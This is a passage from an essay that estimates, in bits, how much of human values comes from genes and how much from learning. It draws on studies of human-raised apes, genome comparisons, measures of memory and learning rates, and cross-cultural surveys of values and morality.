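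Norm enforcement is the largest gap in this evidence. Three-year-old children protest when a puppet breaks the rules of a game, even if this does them no harm. In a 2012 experiment, chimpanzees living in a zoo group punished those who stole food from them but not those who stole from another chimpanzee. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on apes that grew up in human homes, where they would have seen adults enforce rules every day.

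Human rearing most clearly affected whom the apes cared about. When Viki was asked to sort photographs, she put her own picture with the humans and her chimpanzee father's with the animals. Lucy, a chimpanzee who lived with a couple in Oklahoma for about 12 years, directed her sexual interest at men when she matured. As with imprinting in birds, the drive apparently developed without much help, while experience determined its target. The stories about Lucy come largely from the people who raised her, and they had no other animal to compare her with.

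Living with people did not reliably make apes safe around them. Nim bit several of his teachers. In 2009 Travis, an adult chimpanzee who had lived in a Connecticut home since infancy, maimed a friend of his owner. Growing up without other chimpanzees may itself do harm, so these attacks are not clear evidence that inherited aggression persisted despite a human upbringing. Hani Freeman and Stephen Ross studied 60 chimpanzees in 2014 and found that those with more exposure to humans in infancy spent less time grooming others as adults.

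### Does a human upbringing change an ape's mind?

Josep Call and Tomasello proposed in 1996 that an ape raised by people might come to understand others as having intentions, much as a child does, because those people point things out to it, hand it objects and respond as if it meant something by its actions. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes the most extreme version of this enculturation hypothesis, in which human rearing transforms an ape's development and gives it abilities otherwise found only in humans.

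The best-known support is a 1993 experiment on imitation. Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Ann Kruger showed new actions with objects to three apes raised by their mothers, three raised among people, and 16 children. The human-raised apes copied about as well as the children, and the mother-raised apes copied much less. After a two-day delay, the human-raised apes copied better than the children. *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes* cites later work in which young apes raised by humans tended to imitate without any reward, so they may have wanted to copy for its own sake. In a tool-use test described in *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools*, chimpanzees with the most human rearing were also the best at choosing a rake that would work.

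The psychologist Jesse Bering objected that none of this requires a new understanding of minds. An ape in a human home spends years handling household objects and benefiting from watching people, and either experience would help it in an imitation test. Other critics question the comparison group. Many of the apes that score badly have lived in cages or dull enclosures, so human rearing may partly undo the effects of poor captivity rather than add something human. Boesch (2020) argues in *Mothers, environment, and ontogeny affect cognition* that a famous group of seven captive chimpanzees lived in such unusual conditions that nobody should generalize from them to the species.

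In 2005 Tomasello and Malinda Carpenter gave three young human-raised chimpanzees a series of tests designed for human infants. The chimpanzees did well on several, but showed little sign of trying to share attention with a person for its own sake. If that holds for other apes, people can teach an ape to use social information without giving it the motive to share experience that most children have by about their first birthday.

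### What the comparison can establish

These cases indicate that human surroundings alone do not produce human motives, so the genome matters. They are weaker evidence about how it matters, because apes and children in the same house may not have the same experience. The Kelloggs could control what they offered Gua and Donald, but Gua's attention wandered sooner and she copied less, so she took in less. A fairly small genetic change that made faces and voices more interesting could lead to much more cultural learning. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that humans inherit mainly biases of this kind and learn imitation itself from other people. Tomasello thinks humans inherit more than this, including motives for cooperation.

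None of the apes had a complete human upbringing. Gua had spent more than seven months in a cage with her mother, and Nim's caregivers kept changing. Almost no ape stayed in a human home through adulthood. A human child grows up with adults who share its habits and its body, but no ape had parents or playmates with human habits and chimpanzee bodies. So few apes were studied that one animal's unusual personality or a bad separation could also explain much of a result.

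### The genetic difference in bits

As with foster care, the size of the effect doesn't reveal the number of bits behind it, so the DNA needs a separate estimate:

1. The first draft of the chimpanzee genome, published in 2005, differed from the human one at about 35 million single letters.
2. About half of these changes happened on the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line. That is 17.5 million, or one letter in 177.
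3. If changes fell evenly across the genome, the 8.2 to 10.7% of it that is constrained would contain 1.4 to 1.9 million of them.
4. Picking out k changed positions among n takes about k log₂(en/k) bits, where e is about 2.718. With n/k at 177, that is 8.9 bits per change. Saying which of the three other letters replaced the old one takes 1.6 more, for a total of 10.5.
5. The total is 15 to 20 million bits, or roughly 2 MB.

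This is about 3% of the capacity of the constrained DNA. The third step makes the estimate too high, because constrained DNA changes less than the rest. Counting all 35 million letters also makes it too high, because some of them vary from one person to another and so do not separate the species. The estimate is too low in that it omits insertions and deletions. The 2005 draft had about five million of those, and the table below assumes 30 bits for the position, length and contents of each.

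| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 1.9–2.5 MB |
| Selection removed half the changes in constrained DNA | 1.0–1.3 MB |
| Add insertions and deletions | 2.7–3.5 MB |
| Use a higher count of differences | 2.8–3.6 MB |
| Start from a chimpanzee genome instead of the common ancestor's | 3.4–4.4 MB |

The higher count comes from *MUMmer4*, a paper describing a program for comparing genomes. It found that aligned human and chimpanzee DNA differed by 1.93%, compared with 1.23% in the 2005 paper, probably because it covered more of the genome and counted more small insertions and deletions. Getting from Gua's genome to Donald's also requires undoing the changes on the chimpanzee line, so the last row is the one that applies.

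Complete ape genomes have since made the difference look much larger. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 12.5 and 27.3% of an ape genome fails to align with another species' genome or does not match it one to one. These differences affect five to fifteen times as much DNA as single-letter changes do. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* puts the figure at about 15% for humans and chimpanzees. At 2 bits a letter, 15% of the genome would hold about 116 MB, more than fifty times the basic estimate.

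But most of the unmatched DNA is not new information about how to build a human. Much of it consists of repeats, which can be described briefly, and some of the mismatch comes from the limits of alignment programs. Even when the two copies of a single gorilla's genome are aligned with each other, there are gaps over about 14% of their length.

Some of the duplicated DNA does matter. Yoo and colleagues list several human-specific genes linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *NOTCH2NL* and *SRGAP2C*, which arose when older genes were copied. But it takes under 100 bits to describe a copy by stating where the original starts, how long it is and where the copy went. A thousand such copies would add only about 12 kilobytes, plus the information needed to describe any letters that changed afterward.

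A few megabytes is therefore a reasonable working figure for the inherited difference between chimpanzees and humans, which includes upright walking, sparse hair and a larger skull as well as motives. The figure excludes what both species inherit, so the 2 MB does not include the capacity for the misery Gua showed when the Kelloggs left her alone.

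## How much people learn in a lifetime

Unlike a genome, experience has no letters to count, so researchers have estimated how much information it provides using the capacity of the senses, the speed of behavior, scores on memory tests and the number of connections in the brain. The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because they measure different things.

Sensory input, information acted on, information stored and storage capacity are four separate quantities. A woman at a football match, for example, sees the whole stadium but acts on very little of what she sees. A year later she remembers the score and one of the goals, though her brain could store far more matches than she will ever watch. Only what her brain keeps in some form can affect what she wants later.

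### From the senses to behavior

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses this signal, and the optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second to the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. At that rate, one eye would send the brain about 500 terabytes over 20 years of 16-hour days.

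People act on almost none of this information. Zheng and Meister measure the information in behavior by counting the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's rate at about 10 bits per second.

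People take in information at a similar rate. A card-memorizing champion studied a shuffled deck for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order correctly. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so he memorized about 18 bits per second. The record for memorizing binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, corresponds to about 5 bits per second.

Ten bits per second is a round number for people working at or near their best. The New York Times (2024) reports that the average typist manages 51 words per minute, which would be about 4 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list faster activities, such as reading at 28 to 45 bits per second. The rate depends partly on the unit counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) puts speech at about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level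 of words.

At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person would handle about 4.2 billion bits, or 525 megabytes (MB), by the age of 20. People can handle much more information than they store. A typist who copies manuscripts for eight hours at the same rate handles 36 kilobytes (kB) of text but may remember hardly a sentence of it.

Zheng and Meister use the rate of 10 bits per second as a ceiling on learning. At that rate, someone who took in information for 100 years without sleeping would absorb just under 4 gigabytes (GB). But this limits what the brain stores only if no information enters by a faster route. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, considers the findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but thinks the rate could be much higher if unconscious processes such as walking were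 included. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that turning one face of a Rubik's cube involves grip, muscle coordination and constant correction by touch, none of which is counted in the rate. The brain might therefore store more when learning such a skill than the rate of conscious choices suggests.

Zheng and Meister reply that unconscious learning seems to need very little information. In an experiment they cite, growing up surrounded by vertical stripes partly reorganized kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges spanning about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, which amounts to log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information.

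That calculation measures how much easier each edge becomes to predict, not how many bits it takes to describe what the kitten learned. Stating the center and width of the new range to the nearest degree would take about 15 bits. That is still tiny, so the conclusion holds for stripes, but it is less convincing for walking or musical taste, which nobody has reduced to two numbers.

### What people remember

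In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) tried to measure how much information people retain. According to *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988), Landauer reanalyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests sensitive enough to detect even a vague memory. Often, people who had never encountered the material took the same tests, and their scores were used to estimate how many answers came from guessing. Landauer divided the information remembered by the time spent studying and got close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

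Turning a test score into bits requires a model of memory. One of Landauer's calculations assumes that the brain stores a random code for each photograph. Suppose someone studies 1,000 photographs and later mistakes one new photograph in nine for an old one. There are 8,192 possible 13-bit codes, so a new photograph would share a code with an old one about one time in nine. The person's memory therefore performs as well as one that stores 13 bits per photograph.

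In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) note that later experiments on adults and young children gave results within Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits per item. A person can recognize a photograph with that much information but would need far more to redraw it.

At 2 bits per second, 70 years of 16-hour days would add up to about 2.9 billion bits. Landauer also allowed for forgetting, and his methods gave totals of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 MB. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

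It may also leave out some likes and dislikes. In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with severe amnesia who refused to shake his hand after he had pricked her with a hidden pin, although she could not remember the pin. She had learned an aversion that a memory test would not have detected.

Hunter criticized Landauer's work in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The distinction matters because estimates of capacity are far larger. Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, by 5 bits for the strength of each, which gives about 60 terabytes (they round it to 50), or 500,000 times Landauer's total. They consider this a vast overestimate of capacity because it assumes that every combination of strengths would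 produce a working brain.

Other ways of estimating capacity give very different results. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* estimates only 1 to 10 GB before compression, based on the number of neurons. The mathematician John von Neumann got 10²⁰ bits by counting all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, which is closer to measuring how much information the brain transmits than how much it stores.

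Whether synapses hold lifelong memories is also uncertain. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, lists several reasons for doubt. The hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, replaces most of its dendritic spines (the small bumps where many synapses form) every two weeks. Fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid an odor still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though metamorphosis breaks down the relevant synapses. If Cook is right, the number of synapses may not limit long-term memory. His own proposal, that gene activity in the cell nucleus stores memories, is speculative.

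Knowing how much people can store would not tell us how much they learn. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* also estimates knowledge directly, using the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It assumes that an average person's everyday knowledge is about as large as the part of the encyclopedia that the person doesn't know. A person's total knowledge would then be about the size of the encyclopedia, which when compressed fits on two compact discs, or up to about 1.4 GB. This is roughly ten times Landauer's figure, but the assumption about everyday knowledge is not based on any measurement.

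### Counting a language piece by piece

None of these totals separates values from everything else people learn. The method Mollica and Piantadosi used to study language might be a way to do so. They divided knowledge of English into components and asked how many possibilities a learner had to rule out in each. The vocabulary in their study, 40,000 words and idioms, is close to the 42,000 dictionary words that Xie and Alanwar cite for a 20-year-old American.

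| What an English speaker has learned | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Which sounds make up each word | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

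The best guess is about 1.5 MB, so a child would have to retain about 1,900 bits about language every day for 18 years. Each component has its own method:

- **Speech sounds.** A newborn might hear a meaningful difference anywhere in the range of human hearing. Learning where one sound lies in that range takes about 15 bits, and the calculation assumes 50 sounds.
- **Word forms.** The sounds at the start of a word help to predict the rest. A model that used the previous three sounds needed 16 bits to specify an average word, and better prediction would need fewer, so the best guess is 10.
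- **Word meanings.** Words occupy a space with about 300 dimensions, in which similar meanings are close together. Learning "accordion" narrows the possibilities from the whole space to a small region. Distances between words in a lexical database suggested a saving of about 1 bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word.
- **Word frequency.** Volunteers judged which of two words was more common and were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi inferred that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word.
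- **Grammar.** A three-word sentence can group its words in two ways, so knowing the right one takes 1 bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings and takes 14 bits. The estimate adds up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main structures of English.

Two of these calculations seem to contain mistakes. Halving the width of a bell curve provides one bit of information per dimension, but the formula for word meanings counts only half a bit. Correcting it would double that component and raise the total to about 3 MB. In the frequency test, someone who guesses between two words at the same level will be right half the time, so the score fits about two levels better than four, and the estimate falls to about 1 bit per word. Both corrections stay within the published range.

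The largest component also depends on what the learner already knows. Three hundred bits can specify the meaning of "accordion" for someone who already has the 300 dimensions, but a learner who has to build those dimensions from experience needs more information. The low estimate comes from assuming that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to match each to a word, which takes about 14 bits per word.

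People also take in much more language than they store. Xie and Alanwar report that people take in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is about 19 to 250 MB. From this, people retain perhaps 1.5 to 3 MB of knowledge about how the language works, along with some memory of what others said.

### Counting likes and norms

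Nobody seems to have measured how much of what people learn concerns values. But the method used for language can give a rough idea if we count an adult's learned likes, norms and exceptions and estimate the bits for each.

Liking for ordinary kinds of things, such as cheese or thunderstorms, resembles word frequency. Researchers could ask someone which of two things they prefer, for many pairs, repeat the questions a month later, and use the consistency of the answers to estimate how many levels of liking the person distinguishes. If the person distinguished four levels, recording their liking would take 2 bits for each of 40,000 familiar concepts.

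Attachments to particular people, places and objects take more bits, because the description has to identify each one. Byrnes named a brand of chocolate, a river and a neighbor among the things he likes, and suggested that the list could go on for another 5,000 items. If identifying each item takes 300 bits, the same as a word meaning, 5,000 items take 1.5 million bits.

A simple norm might connect three familiar concepts, such as guests, shoes and being indoors in "Guests take off their shoes indoors." Picking one concept out of 40,000 takes 15.3 bits, so three concepts and a 2-bit rating of how serious the norm is take about 48 bits. An exception that adds two more concepts, such as an injury and a foot, takes about 31 more bits.

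| What an adult has learned | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for 40,000 familiar kinds of things | 1 bit each | 2 bits each | 3 bits each |
| Attachments to particular people, places and objects | 1,000 at 100 bits | 5,000 at 300 bits | 20,000 at 1,000 bits |
| Norms, at 48 bits each | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Exceptions, at 31 bits each | 1,000 | 15,000 | 200,000 |
| Total | 27 kB | 286 kB | 3.4 MB |

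These counts are guesses, and the totals vary a hundredfold depending on which guesses are used. The totals may be too high, because likes are not independent. A person who enjoys one kind of cake probably enjoys others, and an innate taste for sugar partly predicts all of these likes.

The estimates may also be too low, because they omit how people resolve conflicts between norms. Five thousand norms make about 12.5 million pairs, and recording which norm wins in each pair would take 1.6 MB. People probably settle many conflicts by asking which norm is more serious, which would add nothing to the total, but some conflicts depend on the details of the case.

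A reader who didn't know what a guest is would also need much of the 1.5 MB for language, which is about five times the middle estimate.

### Comparing learned values with innate drives

If 1% of what people remember concerns values, Landauer's total implies 10 million bits (1.25 MB) of learned values, about six times the 200 kB guess for a description of innate drives. The 1% is arbitrary, but any share above 0.16% would put learned values above 200 kB.

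The innate side is just as uncertain. If drives took up 5% of the constrained DNA's capacity, or about 4.2 MB, learned values would contain more information than drives only if more than 3.3% of Landauer's total concerned values. So the ranking depends on what share of memory concerns values and what share of the genome specifies drives, and nobody has measured either.

Byrnes expects the learned part of human values to be far larger than the innate part. He guesses that describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions of lines of pseudocode, compared with thousands for the innate reward circuitry. He also contrasts the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with the small number of human genes. The synapse count is weak support because it is at best evidence about capacity, and most of that capacity may be redundant or store nothing about desires.

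At 40 one-byte characters per line, a million lines would take 40 MB, about a third of everything people remember by Landauer's estimate. A billion lines would take 40 GB, ten times what Zheng and Meister's sleepless learner could absorb in a century. Compression might reduce that to one bit per character, or 5 GB, which is still slightly more than the learner could absorb. The top of Byrnes's range is therefore plausible only if the lines are highly repetitive or people learn a great deal that neither memory tests nor measurements of conscious behavior detect.

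## Which values are universal and which vary by culture

Societies with little contact want different things, as one might expect if people learn most of their values, but how much they differ depends on how specifically one describes a value.

### Motives, themes and rules

A value can be universal at three levels. A motive is universal if nearly everyone has it. A moral theme is universal if every society recognizes it, even if some members don't care about it. A rule is universal if every society applies it to the same people in the same cases. Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, counts ownership among the traits expressed in all known human populations. This claim is about a theme, so it is compatible with disagreement over rules, such as who inherits a farm.

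| Subject | Motive | Theme | Where rules differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incest | Little sexual interest in people one grew up with | Some relatives are off limits | Whether cousins may marry, and which ones |
| Property | Dislike of losing what one holds | Stealing from one's own group is wrong | Who may own land, animals or other people |
| Fairness | Resentment at getting less than others | Rivals should divide a disputed good, not fight over it | Whether shares should be equal or depend on rank, need or effort |

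In parts of Taiwan, families used to adopt an infant girl and raise her beside the boy she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met later in life, which suggests that growing up together dampens desire. Nearly every society also forbids sex within the immediate family, although census returns from Roman Egypt record many marriages between brothers and sisters. (Some historians think that many of the husbands were adopted sons.)

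Beyond the immediate family, societies can have opposite rules about marrying relatives. Many have encouraged a man to marry his mother's brother's daughter and forbidden him to marry his father's brother's daughter. In parts of the Middle East, the father's brother's daughter is the preferred bride. The two cousins are equally related to him, so an innate aversion to inbreeding cannot by itself explain either preference.

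Societies agree less on specific rules than on general themes, partly as a matter of logic. Every society with a particular rule about cousins also has the general theme that the rule falls under, but societies with the same theme can have different rules. Knowing a universal theme may therefore reveal very little about a society's specific rules. If the theme is compatible with 32 equally likely versions of a rule, someone who knows the theme still needs 5 bits to specify the version a particular society follows.

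### Lists and rankings

The best-known list of human universals comes from the anthropologist Donald Brown. Brown (2004) reports in *Human universals, human nature & human culture* that researchers have identified hundreds. Most are not values. The alphabetical list in Brown's *Human Universals* (2002), for example, includes antonyms, attachment and baby talk near its start.

Brown also distinguishes several kinds of universal. Keeping dogs is a near universal, because a very few peoples had no dogs. A conditional universal appears in every culture that meets some condition. For example, not every culture prefers one hand to the other, but those that do prefer the right. In such cases people share the underlying cause, so a survey of behavior alone could miss it.

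Brown concedes that most claims of universality do not rest on rigorous sampling. His 1991 book on universals contains no data, and critics reasonably treat its entries as hypotheses. He replies that even two societies can be informative if they are different enough. For example, in the 1930s Australian prospectors filmed their first meeting with people in an isolated New Guinea valley, and the two groups shared much that neither could easily have borrowed from the other.

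Questionnaires allow a more systematic comparison. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, distinguishes ten types of value by their goals, such as power, achievement, security, tradition and benevolence. He arranges them in a circle where neighbors are compatible and opposites conflict. Someone who cares a lot about power will probably also care about achievement and care less about the welfare of strangers. Schwartz tested the theory with 97 samples from 44 countries. The two opposing pairs of values in the twin studies of heritability come from this circle.

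A shared structure reduces the information needed to describe a person's values, even if priorities differ. Ten values can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so stating one ranking takes 21.8 bits. If importance always declined around the circle on both sides of a person's top value, only 2,560 rankings would be possible (ten choices for the top value, then eight left-or-right choices), and stating one would take 11.3 bits. Real people follow the circle only loosely, so the true reduction is smaller. In 2011 Schwartz and two colleagues concluded that the circle fits somewhat less well in less developed societies.

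People in different cultures also rank values fairly similarly. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared three kinds of samples: national samples, teachers in 56 nations, and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) usually ranked highest. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) found more consensus than disagreement across countries in three data sets, the largest of which covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for having a meaning shared within a culture but not across cultures.

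Students in different countries may resemble one another more than their compatriots do, which would exaggerate the agreement. Fischer and Schwartz's largest data set avoids this problem because its samples were nationally representative. But on a questionnaire about guiding principles, people rate honesty or helpfulness in the abstract, so a judge who takes a bribe to help his nephew may rate both very highly.

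### Cooperation in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) examine what societies praise. They regard morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation and predict that every society will approve of seven kinds of cooperative behavior.

The evidence came from an archive of ethnographies, the descriptions that anthropologists write after living with a people. The sample was 60 societies drawn at random within world regions. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages and the work of an ethnographer who had stayed more than a year and could speak the language. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and considered 1,426 of them relevant. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded those 1,426.

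In 961 of 962 cases, the society approved of the behavior. The exception was a passage about the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft as a sign of dominance. Seven other passages show the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

An absence of counterexamples means more when many societies have data. If a share q of all societies rejected a behavior, a random sample of n societies would include none of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the sample can reasonably hide:

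| Behavior | Societies with evidence of approval (of 60) | Share that could reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 5% |
| Helping family | 47 | 6% |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 7% |
| Returning favors and injuries | 43 | 7% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 8% |
| Being brave | 32 | 9% |
| Dividing disputed goods | 9 | 28% |

Approval of fairness could therefore be far from universal on this evidence, but the low count probably reflects what ethnographers happened to write down. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also had more of the seven values recorded (r = 0.43). Curry and colleagues also defined fairness narrowly, counting only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder at first counted ordinary sharing as well, and agreed with the others on fairness little more often than chance.

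The evidence for property is better, but the coding rules made approval easy to find. The bare phrase "property rights" counted as approval, and the definition of respecting property required people not to steal "from your group at least". A society that honored cattle raids on its neighbors could therefore be coded as respecting property. Curry and colleagues also note that societies varied widely in who could own what. If they had coded women's land or children's possessions separately, each category would have appeared in fewer societies.

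In a comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people everywhere also treat sex and the handling of corpses as moral matters, though these have no obvious connection to cooperation. His objection counts against the theory that morality is cooperation, but not against the finding that people widely approve of cooperating.

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words related to each of the seven values. It again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences by region and way of making a living. The results matched the earlier hand coding fairly well. But word counts are a crude way to tell praise from a report of an argument, and the larger sample still reflects the ethnographers' interests, as the earlier one did.

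Neither study measured how strongly people held a value or which value took priority when two conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies ranked family above group and others ranked group above family. Much of the variation between cultures may lie in this ranking. Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so specifying a society's ranking could take up to 12.3 bits even if all societies accepted all seven.

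### Dividing money, and choosing whom to save

In economic games, being fair costs players money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum with an anonymous partner. If the partner accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise, both get nothing. A purely selfish partner would accept any amount, so a proposer who expected selfishness would offer almost nothing.

Starting in the late 1990s, Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran such games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, with stakes that were typically worth a day's wages or more. Average offers ranged from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in rich countries usually offer 40 to 50%. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea,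 some people refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation.

None of the 15 groups behaved as selfishly as textbooks predict, so some concern for fairness, or fear of others who care about it, seems to be general. But the groups did not agree on what is fair. Local custom could even determine how people understood a game. The Orma of Kenya recognized a related game as *harambee*, their usual way of collecting money for projects such as schools, and played it that way.

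Groups with more market trade, and those whose livelihoods depended more on cooperation, tended to offer more in the games. A player's own wealth, age and sex predicted little. Fifteen groups are too few to support much of a theory, and most were represented by a few dozen players from a handful of villages. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke finds a similar pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Where money and trade between communities were more common, the stories emphasized trust, helpful behavior and universal moral rules more. Finding the link in evidence as different as games and folklore makes it more believable, though trusting people may also be more likely to take up trade.

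The Moral Machine, an online experiment, had a far larger sample and much less control over who took part. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose whom it should kill. Edmond Awad and his colleagues reported in 2018 on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

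Across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the same preferences appeared but varied in strength. The preference for saving the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Middle Eastern countries. In another cluster, which included much of Latin America, the preference for humans over pets was weaker, though people there still favored humans.

The Moral Machine's respondents were volunteers with internet access, and a large share were young men with some college education, so they may have been unusual even in their own countries. Henrich, Blasi and colleagues (2022), in *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes*, warn of the same problem in psychology generally, where most participants are unusual by global and historical standards. Respondents also had to choose between potential victims. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that when people could treat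 two potential victims equally, they often did. Some of the preferences the Moral Machine recorded may therefore reflect how people break ties.

### How much lies between countries

Averages can make nations look more different than their citizens are. Two countries may have different average views on divorce while most of the disagreement about it takes place within each of them. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variance that lies between groups:

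ICC = (variance between countries) / (variance between countries + variance within them).

Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated how much of the variance in answers to 243 questions was between countries. The questions came from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults. Differences between countries accounted for 31% of the variance in attitudes to sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 13% for economic values and 9% for views of science and technology. They did not account for more than half of the variance on any question. Saucier (2014) also found the largest national differences in religion, family roles and nationalism, rather than in the general values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study.

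The formula that converts heritability into mutual information also applies here, if answers roughly follow bell curves. Even for sexuality, knowing which country someone comes from gives only about 0.27 bits of information on their position on the scale, compared with 0.07 bits for science and technology.

A country share can be low because people everywhere agree or because every country is divided in the same way. In the survey, family has a low share because almost everyone in every country calls it important. A question that split every country evenly would have an even lower share, zero, but the value behind it would not be universal.

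Careless answers make the measured share of variance between countries too low. Suppose the true variance is 1 between countries and 4 within them, so the country share is 20%. If people misread questions or tick boxes at random, and this adds 5 to the variance within each country, the measured share falls to 10%. Differences in translation, or in how readily people choose extreme answers, can raise the measured share.

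In 2020 Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues borrowed a measure of genetic distance, F_ST, to turn survey answers into a cultural distance between countries. For a yes-or-no question, let H be the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. Then

F_ST = (H_pooled − H_within) / H_pooled.

If 80% of people in one country and 20% in another say yes to a question, two people from the same country disagree 32% of the time, while two people drawn from the pooled population disagree 50% of the time. F_ST is the difference between these rates divided by the pooled rate, or 0.36. If the figures are 60% and 40%, it is only 0.04. Across many questions and 80 countries, Canada and Australia were close to the United States on this measure, and several Middle Eastern countries were far from it.

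An earlier study by Adrian Bell and his colleagues compared the cultural and genetic distances between neighboring countries. The cultural F_ST averaged 0.08 and the genetic F_ST about 0.005. Neighbors therefore differ much more in their survey answers than in their DNA, so genes are unlikely to explain most of the cultural gap. The comparison doesn't cover genes that all people share.

All these numbers depend on which questions researchers ask. Researchers who want to study differences leave out questions that everyone would answer the same way, such as whether parents should feed their babies. If they added a hundred of those, countries would look much more alike, even though no one's values had changed.

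### Why universal does not mean genetic

If a value appeared in every society, genes could explain it, but Brown attributes universals to two other sources too. Some universals are inventions, such as cooking and the use of fire, that are so old and useful that people took them everywhere they went. Other universals reflect physical facts that everyone encounters. For instance, every language has words for kin because everyone has parents.

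Shared problems can produce shared morals in a similar way. Two herders who share a well will both lose by fighting over it every morning, and taking turns is an easy solution to find. Herders on another continent could find the same solution without a gene for taking turns or any contact with the first pair. Brown's list also includes wariness of snakes, but the experiments on rhesus monkeys showed that even a partly genetic fear may depend on learning.

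Common descent and contact also inflate the apparent number of independent cases. If 40 villages inherited a marriage rule from one ancestral village, they provide one piece of evidence, not 40, that people tend to adopt such a rule. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues chose their 60 societies partly to reduce it, but admit that the sample does not remove it completely. Missionaries and colonial governments had also reached many of these societies before the ethnographers did.

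### Why variation does not exclude genes

Genes can also help produce differences between cultures. Tooby and Cosmides contrasted transmitted culture, which people get from one another, with evoked culture, in which the same inherited mechanism responds differently to different conditions. They compared evoked culture to identical jukeboxes that play different songs depending on where they are.

The anthropologists Hillard Kaplan and Kim Hill found that the Aché of Paraguay shared meat widely across the band but kept more of their gathered plant food within the family. Hunting depends heavily on luck, and a hunter may bring home nothing one day and more than his family can eat the next. Since the same people follow both practices, different upbringings cannot explain the contrast. An inherited tendency to share whatever depends on luck could explain it, but so could a sensible custom.

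Brown suggests two other ways in which shared motives lead to different behavior. People may inherit a mechanism that averages the faces they see and makes them prefer faces close to a projection from that average, so standards of beauty would vary with the population. Shared motives may also conflict, and which one prevails depends on circumstances. For example, someone may ignore hunger for a day to keep the approval of neighbors who are fasting.

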